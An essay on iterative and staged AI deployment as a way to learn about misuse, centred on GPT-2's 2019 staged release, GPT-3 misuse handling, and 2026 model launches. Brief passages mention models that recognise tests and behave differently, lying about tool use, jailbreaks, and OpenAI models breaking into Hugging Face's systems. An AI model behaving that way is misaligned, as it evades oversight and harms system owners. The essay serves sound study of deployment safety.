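# Iterative deployment as a way to gather evidence about AI misuse

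## What is iterative deployment?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system, or a series of them, in steps, so that each step informs the next. A developer releases a system to real users, watches how they use it, changes the system or the rules around it, and decides what to release next and to whom. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has adopted this as a principle. Its early 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives three reasons: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to get the benefits of AI to people.

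Misuse here means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, or to break the law or the provider's rules. It doesn't include failures such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. OpenAI's definition is somewhat looser and covers uses that "violate laws and democratic values", including censorship and personalised propaganda as well as scams.

A staged release is a narrower practice, a planned sequence for one system in which the size of the model, the number of users or the permitted functions grow over time. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue any passage a user gives it). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that staging leaves time between releases to analyse risks and lets the developer use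 findings from the smaller versions to guide what it does with the larger ones.

Iterative deployment can span many models, with one model's launch meant to supply evidence for another's. In April 2026 Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.7 with new automatic blocks on hacking requests. Apart from some early testers, all customers got it on the same day, so the launch itself was hardly staged. But Anthropic explains in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it wanted to see how the blocks held up in real use before it released Mythos, a stronger class of model, more broadly.

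Staged release and iterative deployment can be hard to tell apart. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it calls a "Mythos-class" model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) treats it as the public version of a model that, less than three months earlier, only a handful of organisations could use, but it could equally be called a new model in a series. The history of GPT-2 is also disputed. OpenAI's 2025 statement presents its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an older outlook that expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at the company, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). On the definitions above, GPT-2 was both a staged release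 and an iterative deployment.

In principle, the developer makes a new decision at each stage. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* tells developers planning a phased rollout to pick the advice for their current stage and revisit it as their plans progress. Some plans also contain a stop rule, a condition written down in advance under which the developer delays or cancels the next stage. A plan without a stop rule is still a staged release, but it doesn't specify what would be a reason to halt.

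### What a developer can stage

In the original case, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them tends to write more coherent text.

A developer can also keep the model the same and vary the number of people who may use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. People or organisations given access before everyone else are called an early-access group. The last stage is general availability, when any customer can use the system.

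Developers choose which kinds of users get access as well as how many. Anthropic selected its fifty-odd organisations from those that build or maintain software on which others depend. A trusted access programme makes this sort of selection permanent by giving vetted users abilities that the public does not get. One example is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which invites security professionals to use Opus 4.7 for work such as penetration testing (attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weak points). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general design, in which users who pass a review reach the full model through a separate, secured connection and everybody else gets a version without the risky ability. It also suggests using staged deployment to find out how strict the review should be.

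Developers can also limit what users may do with a model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. That API allowed only queries, as Solaiman notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer can add functions later, such as further training on a customer's own data. Developers restrict use by subject too, usually with classifiers, which are separate automated systems that check requests and answers and flag or block those that look harmful. When a request to Fable 5 falls into a high-risk area of biology or cybersecurity, the system blocks the response and in most cases an older and weaker model answers instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Safeguards are any measures to prevent, block or detect misuse, including classifiers,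 account checks and training a model to refuse.

Usage limits control how much each person can do. A limit can be a cap on requests per hour or a price. According to Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions until 22 June 2026 and planned to charge usage credits after that unless it had spare capacity.

Finally, a developer can offer a model on its own servers before releasing its weights, or trained parameters, for download. Once a model is open-weight, meaning that people can download the weights and run it on their own machines, the developer can neither observe its use nor recall it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). It is not clear how common such intervals are. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk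 Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of staged deployment. They add that the lack of a mention does not prove that a developer skipped the step.

Developers can combine these approaches. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists staged access as one possible safety measure. It describes three forms: limiting API access to vetted users, expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, and waiting before letting anyone download the parameters.

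### The scale of release options, and which steps a developer can reverse

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, published the 2023 paper after moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The paper sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. More open access makes outside research and auditing easier but makes risks harder to control. The paper doesn't rank the levels by whether a developer can reverse a release, but that mostly depends on who holds the model's weights.

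| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen | There is no access to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 in 2019 | It depends on what each stage hands over |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other software, with more room for research | GPT-3 | Yes |
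| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

"Gradual or staged" differs from the other levels because it describes movement along the scale rather than a position on it. Gating can also apply at more than one level, since a developer can restrict either a hosted model or a downloadable one to selected people.

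A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can patch the model, close accounts or shut the model down. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing those weights, but it has no reliable way to roll back or disable the copies people have already downloaded.

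The developer does not always decide whether to withdraw a hosted model. Companies normally choose the release levels and staging for their own interfaces, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out before proposing that regulators run the tiers instead. In June 2026, however, the US government issued an export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic was able to comply and took both models offline. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* carries a later notice that they were back.

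A release step that looks reversible may not be, because a developer cannot delete a model's weights from other people's computers, even if it chose who could download them. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted version, and somebody leaked the weights twelve days later. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to academic researchers and others case by case, and within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues describe the LLaMA leak in *Democratising AI* (2023) and say it was predictable.

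OpenAI published downloadable weights at every stage of GPT-2's release, so it could not recall a version that was already out. It could only hold back the next one, and even that had limits, because others could build their own once the company had described the model.

Withdrawing a system also does not undo what people have already done with it. For example, closing a fraudster's account does not return the stolen money. Even a release that can be fully reversed can therefore cause irreversible harm, meaning harm that withdrawing the system cannot repair.

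### Four purposes

People often give several reasons at once for releasing AI in steps. It helps to consider each one separately, because a release can serve one purpose without serving the others.

One purpose of iterative deployment is to learn about misuse. Seger and colleagues argue that a developer whose tool is widely used hears about applications and abuses in more settings than its staff could have tested or even imagined. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, the expected gain from making a decision after seeing evidence instead of before. The developer gains only if someone examines the evidence and it could change a later decision.

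Iterative deployment can also serve a separate aim, which is to limit exposure. Fewer people can exploit an undiscovered flaw while access is narrow. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a vulnerability that surfaces early in a gradual release may do less damage than the same vulnerability in a more capable version.

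A developer may also want to give defenders time. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Its members use the model to find and fix holes in their own software before attackers have a comparable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) describes the restriction as giving the software industry time to prepare. OpenAI had a similar aim in 2019, when it hoped that the delay would let researchers work on countermeasures and let the public grow more sceptical of what it reads.

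Some staging also has to do with demand or publicity. Servers are finite, which is the obvious explanation for a price that depends on spare capacity. In 2019, critics asked whether OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a stunt to make it sound more powerful than it was. Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document on a model's abilities and test results) for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so without putting the model on sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A restricted release tends to attract attention whether or not the developer wants it, so the attention is poor evidence that the developer was seeking publicity.

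A release can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to learn, but every customer had access, so it relied on the blocks and the model's weaker hacking skills to limit exposure. Glasswing limited exposure and gave defenders time, but one would not expect to observe much crime among companies busy repairing their own software. Usage credits reduce demand but provide no evidence about misuse unless someone also studies the traffic. A waiting list that no one monitors only limits exposure. Kimi K3's purpose is harder to determine. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Moonshot's eleven-day interval was short by comparison, but it is unclear from the dates alone what the company wanted from it.

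### Evidence from use and evidence from tests

Before a release, developers run capability tests, which give a model tasks and score the results. Some are question sets or coding exercises, and others are controlled studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it. Developers also commission red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system cause harm. The EU code of practice calls for evaluations of this kind and, separately, for monitoring once a model is on the market. Its examples of monitoring include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and tracking of public forums and known malware.

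Testing can show what a system is able to do when someone sets out to make it do so, but developers need to observe real use to learn what people try, how often they try it, and sometimes what comes of it. For example, a red team might establish that a model can write a convincing phishing email without learning whether fraudsters will use it, which languages they will write in, or whether they already have a cheaper tool that works well enough. More testing can't settle those questions, because the answers depend on other people's choices. Wide use also reveals abilities that nobody thought to test. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that proves unexpectedly good at giving convincing medical advice, although its developer never built it for that or checked its accuracy.

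Tests, however, can cover versions of a model that should not be released. An evaluator can remove the safeguards and examine the model's most dangerous abilities in private, which is partly why the EU code has developers give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures. Evidence from deployment mostly concerns the system with its safeguards on, and a developer learns of an attempted misuse only after somebody has made the attempt.

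The evidence also depends on what the developer can observe. In 2019 OpenAI monitored online forums where amateurs discussed GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues warned that state-backed groups are much harder to observe, so the absence of visible misuse did not rule it out. A developer has request logs for a model it hosts, but for an open-weight model it has to rely on download counts, public discussion and incidents that come to light.

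The two kinds of evidence partly overlap, since red-teaming can continue after launch and an early-access group may include people whose job is to attack the system. They differ in whether the person attempting misuse was acting at the developer's request or for their own reasons.

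## What did OpenAI learn from releasing GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The company had trained the full model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could often continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a model could do them at scale.

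OpenAI staged the release by size because larger versions wrote more reliably. Even the full model needed a few tries to produce a good passage. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable, and on technical subjects it could do badly. A spammer using it would have had to read the output and discard much of it, and more still with a smaller version. OpenAI therefore saw less risk in the small versions and hoped to learn from them before it published the large ones.

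OpenAI had no full release schedule in February. It held back the full model, the training code and the dataset, gave some news outlets a limited demonstration, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk.

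OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, when it published the version with 355 million parameters. (Its early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, such as 345 million for this one.) The company judged that this version carried more risk than the smallest but much less than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. It said it also considered how much human effort the model needed to produce usable text, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts inferred about misuse that nobody could observe.

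The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. OpenAI said then that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change that plan. It did not say what kind of finding or how much malicious use would change it, so the plan was looser than a stop rule. In November, OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

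### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI watched public forums for signs that people were abusing GPT-2 or planning to. To interpret what they saw, Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill and few resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. People in the middle tier can program and are willing to build a malicious product, as some scammers do. The top tier consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

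OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to the 774-million-parameter version and to the full model, which was still unreleased. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of chosen texts. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, which is a separate problem from misuse.

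OpenAI's own staff worked on detection. In May they published about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each combination of model and settings. The samples covered all four model sizes, so outside researchers could study the largest version's writing without having the model.

### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell showed people news articles and asked whether they were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, and 83% judged real New York Times articles credible. A person had picked out some of the model's samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% figure describes GPT-2 with a human editor. OpenAI said in its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version that results like this made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

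Researchers at Cornell then asked people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI considered the last increase marginal and said the result made it more inclined to release the full model.

This is a sensible way to use a staged release. Once the 774-million-parameter version was public, what mattered was how much the full model would add, and it added only 0.19 points to the credibility score. But a model's usefulness to a propagandist depends on more than credibility. The survey doesn't measure, for example, how many bad samples someone would have to discard for each good one. A developer who compares each version only to the one before it can also take a long series of small steps without ever considering the total increase. Here the total was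 still modest, at 0.84 points from the May version to the November one.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each position. Detection software did poorly on this text, although the researchers thought the software's results could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study established that an extremist group with some technical ability could produce such propaganda, but not whether any group wanted to.

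OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It detected about 95% of text from the full model. OpenAI considered that rate too low for the detector to work alone, and had said in August that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

For example, suppose people write a million posts on a website, GPT-2 writes another 10,000, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 50,000 of the human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and 1,000 of the human ones, so only about one in eleven would be human.

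A real attacker's text would also have been harder to detect. OpenAI trained the detector on unmodified GPT-2 output, and the company's research suggested that fine-tuning a model makes its text harder to catch. Accuracy depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text. Text from larger models was generally harder to detect, but detectors trained on it were more robust. This gave OpenAI a reason to publish the full model, which would help people build better detectors. The company acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help attackers evade it.

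None of these studies required a public release, since Cornell and Middlebury could have worked with private access and OpenAI could have built its detector without sharing the model. The staged release did help by giving them nine months to do the work. But only a public release could provide evidence of what outsiders did with GPT-2 without being asked. Much of what they did was harmless. For example, a developer named Adam King built a website where anyone could try the model, and another project turned it into a tool for completing computer code.

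### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could show

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no malicious code, written instructions or actual cases of misuse. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

How much we can learn from finding no misuse depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice it. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that some group is misusing the model. If monitoring had an 80% chance of catching that group, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 17%. If monitoring had a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

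Forum monitoring was probably a fairly good way to detect the lowest tier of attackers, because beginners tend to ask for help, share what they have made and boast about it. A scammer with a working product has more reason to keep quiet, and Solaiman and colleagues recognised that state-backed groups are even harder to observe. OpenAI had no other good way to find such attackers. It had no request logs to check because the weights were public, and its detector could produce too many false alarms for OpenAI to trust a search of the internet for GPT-2's writing.

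The November finding is therefore decent evidence against widespread misuse by amateurs, but weak evidence about everyone else. It also covers a short period, since the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months and OpenAI's own release of the full model had no record of public use.

Later events suggest that the finding was roughly right about GPT-2. Jack Clark, who was on the team that released it, wrote five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He wrote that the effects had also been less significant so far than the team expected. He thinks the most disruptive use of language models has been low-grade content that people publish to make money, which was not on the list.

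Clark's explanation is that the team had imagined an attacker with skill and resources similar to OpenAI's, and few such attackers exist. Abuse became common only once products like ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. GPT-2 took some technical skill to download and run, so nine months with little visible misuse were weak evidence of what people would do with a more convenient tool. OpenAI recognised part of this in November, when it said that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent.

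### Outsiders rebuilt the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size version, and some had deliberately held back. OpenAI said that Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches. The second team kept the large versions of its model, GROVER, private while it studied how to detect their output. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, and pointed out that this matched what others had already made public. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

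This restraint ended before November. After the August release, a group at Brown University trained its own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and put the weights online. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the computing cost at about $50,000. The group's announcement, *OpenGPT-2*, argued that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on such models being hard to replicate. The two lead researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, aged 23 and 24, wanted to show that people outside elite laboratories could build this kind of software. They also argued that language models were the best available defence against machine-written text, so releasing one would help people prepare.

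By August, the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

By then OpenAI had little left to decide, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the one from Brown. Further delay would have protected very few people, regardless of what Cornell or Middlebury had found. This raises the question of whether GPT-2 was a real test of staged release. Finishing the plan still made some sense as a demonstration for other developers.

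Clark suspects that the staging encouraged the replications. In his view, people saw OpenAI depart from the field's custom of publishing models and wanted to prove it wrong, and he thinks there would have been fewer copies if the company had released GPT-2 in full at the start. The Brown group's stated reasons fit this account. But some groups copied OpenAI's caution, which is evidence against it. Even GROVER, which Clark includes among the systems that the backlash produced, had its large versions held back by its developers. The staging probably provoked some people into replicating GPT-2 and persuaded others to be careful about releasing their own models.

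The delay could only have been temporary. Willison (2026) relays an estimate that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 by January 2026.

### The critics in 2019

Many researchers wanted OpenAI to release the full model at once. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter arguing that GPT-2 was too important to hold back. Others objected that OpenAI had no evidence that people could abuse the model in the ways it described. VentureBeat also reported a complaint that withholding the code unfairly hurt scientists who lacked the resources to replicate the work. Groups that could rebuild GPT-2 didn't need OpenAI to release it, so the delay most affected people with less money, whatever their intentions.

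Some arguments for release were more tentative. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching and research group fast.ai published the day after the announcement, presents a case for releasing the model. Its author declined to say whether OpenAI should have released it, and focused on the case for release because few people had yet argued it thoughtfully.

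The Gradient also published the opposite view, in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. It responds to people who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, another tool for making fakes that society had learned to live with. It argues that fakes had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The essay concludes that OpenAI was right to withhold the model and that developers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

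The critics who asked for evidence had a point, and Clark now largely agrees with them. He thinks the team correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but did too few experiments to support each prediction. The team warned, for example, that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but had no experiment to support this. The study of fake news articles was an exception, and he found that it helped to ground the discussion. But evidence of actual misuse would have been hard to produce before anyone outside OpenAI had the model, so demanding it before agreeing to any delay in effect means asking for the release to come first.

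### The dispute in 2025

The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. OpenAI explained that, on that view, a developer has to practise for the leap by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It contrasted this with iterative deployment, which it based on the view that progress is continuous. An early critique quotes the passage with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so OpenAI appears to have softened the wording.

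Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release, replied that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of it had depended on expecting a leap. In response to the charge that the caution was excessive, he conceded that an immediate full release would probably have turned out fine, TechCrunch also reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. But OpenAI didn't know that in 2019, and he thinks gambling on it would have been irresponsible given the information it had.

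The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. The February announcement justified the delay by citing spam, fake news and impersonation, which a model could make worse without any leap in progress. Clark recalls that the team was excited by how steadily performance rose with size, and that they looked at GPT-2 and thought of the stronger models that would come from scaling it up. People who reason this way expect continuous progress. OpenAI's later account is right that the release was partly a rehearsal, since the company said in 2019 that it hoped its test case would help developers of future powerful models. But the company could have been rehearsing for gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

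The critique *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* defends OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2. It argues that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a release is harmless while the developer can still switch the system off, and that OpenAI did this with GPT-2. The second claim is wrong, because OpenAI could not switch off a version once people had downloaded its weights.

Brundage was more worried about the future than about GPT-2's reputation. Nolan reported that he thought the new account set a burden of proof under which OpenAI would treat concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 shows how hard that standard would be to meet, because after nine months of monitoring and research with four partner organisations, OpenAI still couldn't tell whether the most capable attackers were using the model.

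## Why might gradual release reveal misuse safely?

OpenAI's general argument for iterative deployment starts from the claim that AI progress is continuous. In its 2025 statement, it describes artificial general intelligence (AI that can do mental work about as well as a person) as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more useful than the last, a developer can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

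The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected to an earlier version of this claim in 2023, in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address safety problems. Mizrahi replied that the phrase doesn't explain how releasing a product repeatedly is supposed to fix anything, and called it "utterly empty as a safety measure". Mizrahi is right that a release doesn't fix anything by itself, because someone has to learn from it and act before the harm becomes large.

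The full argument has five premises:

1. Tests before release miss important kinds of misuse.
2. A limited release exposes some of that misuse.
3. The harm at that stage is small, or the developer can repair it.
4. The developer detects the misuse and acts on it before expanding access.
5. The next stage resembles the last one closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

If any of these assumptions is false, the argument fails. They can all hold for one kind of misuse but not for another, so a release plan that works well against spam might be useless against bioterrorism.

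### What tests miss

The best support for the first premise comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to outside developers in June 2020. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

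The example is good evidence that developers mispredict how people will use a model. It is weaker evidence that tests miss the most serious kinds of misuse, because most of the surprises OpenAI mentions were less serious than what it had feared.

Tests have also become more realistic since then. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI then counts the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after launch. It made forecasts for 20 types of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate might be 15 or about 7. The Decoder reports that,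 92% of the time, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common.

Models can often recognise ordinary tests and may behave differently as a result. The simulation also avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but it labelled conventional test sets that way almost 100% of the time.

A developer that can forecast problems this well may have less need to learn about them from a new release, but the method predicts the behaviour of models much better than that of attackers. The old conversations don't include what people will attempt with a more capable model. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the most serious misuse may well be rarer than that. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone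 planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out. The company also had those conversations only because it had released earlier models.

A different objection is that tests can find the most alarming dangers without any release. Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had established that the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one assessment in which Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI needed customers only to learn how criminals would try to use this ability.

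### What a limited release exposes, and at what cost

A small trial can sometimes correct a developer's mistaken beliefs about misuse. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles. It then let a few customers generate longer text and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can make misleading content look popular.

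Limited use has also exposed failures in a model's own conduct, when nobody was trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a new model internally saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

Software engineers have long released products this way. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes "canary releases", in which engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new version and compare its quality, speed and cost with the old one. They do this because offline tests can't fully predict how a system will behave in use. Slow or poor answers tend to show up in ordinary traffic, but misuse is harder to spot because attackers are rare, try to hide, and can wait for general availability if they suspect the developer is watching early users closely.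 The main objection to the premise that early use reveals misuse is that early users are too few and too unlike attackers to show much.

The third premise, that the harm stays small, is best supported for hosted releases, because the developer can still patch or withdraw the model. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend starting with a few selected customers, and OpenAI did something similar by giving a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first.

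Keeping the harm small can conflict with learning about misuse, because trustworthy organisations like the members of Project Glasswing will probably misuse a model very little. A developer that gives anonymous users access will probably learn more, but those users will probably also do more harm.

Some critics think the damage outweighs what developers learn. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. This is true of any method of learning from actual misuse, because somebody has to attempt the misuse first. The tradeoff seems reasonable when the harm is a few batches of spam. It is much less reasonable when one user could do most of the damage, since limiting the number of users then does little to limit the harm.

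### Detecting misuse before expanding access

OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is also the best support for the fourth premise. The company started with a private trial, kept a waiting list for more than a year, and built classifiers for content that broke its rules. By its own account, it ended the waiting list after becoming confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, so the expansion depended on progress in detection.

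The same account contains evidence against the premise. OpenAI admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse when it had no clear policy on it. A company is least likely to have a policy on misuse it didn't foresee, and finding unforeseen misuse is the main reason to run a trial. We should therefore expect developers to respond most slowly to the most informative cases.

The time between stages matters because a developer needs it to notice a new kind of misuse, investigate it and build a safeguard. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying customers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier that year, OpenAI didn't find out for a week. OpenAI has added more monitoring since,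 and it kept Astra's strongest hacking functions restricted for longer. Still, a few days is very little time to find and address a new kind of misuse.

A developer also has to be willing to act on what it finds. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) present an economic model in which a developer can try a system on some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer earns the revenue but bears only part of the harm, and it is more optimistic than the rest of society. As a result, it runs larger trials than would be best for society, and it sometimes releases the system fully after the trial has given society good reason to withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator make both decisions.

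Mizrahi compares iterative deployment with medicine, where companies also test drugs in phases on growing numbers of people, but must make a case for safety and effectiveness before selling them for general use. The critique *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* accepts iterative deployment for now, on the condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". It suggests that OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety argument happens to support the same choice at present. If so, business and safety reasons could support different choices later.

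### Whether the lessons carry over

The fifth premise is easiest to defend when a developer releases one model to a growing number of people. Because the model stays the same, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards) that works for an early user will work for later ones until the developer blocks it. The new users may have different aims, but the developer at least knows the model.

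OpenAI's continuity argument concerns a harder case, in which a developer uses one model to prepare for the next, but it too has some support. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it rated as highly capable in that area. It checks new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier testing. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lessons about safeguards can evidently carry over from one model to another. But OpenAI attributes much of this progress to red-teaming and new training techniques, so it isn't clear how much came from watching customers.

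Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that successive OpenAI models are similar enough in their effects for iterative deployment to work well. He told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. This may be impractical for OpenAI, because some of its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones.

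I think of this as a gap between two claims that OpenAI's argument runs together.

Even if progress is continuous, two consecutive releases can differ a lot, either because progress is fast or because the developer waits a long time between them.

Steady improvement can also have abrupt effects. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A developer that watched people use the 50% model would see almost no successful attacks and could easily conclude that this kind of misuse was not a serious problem.

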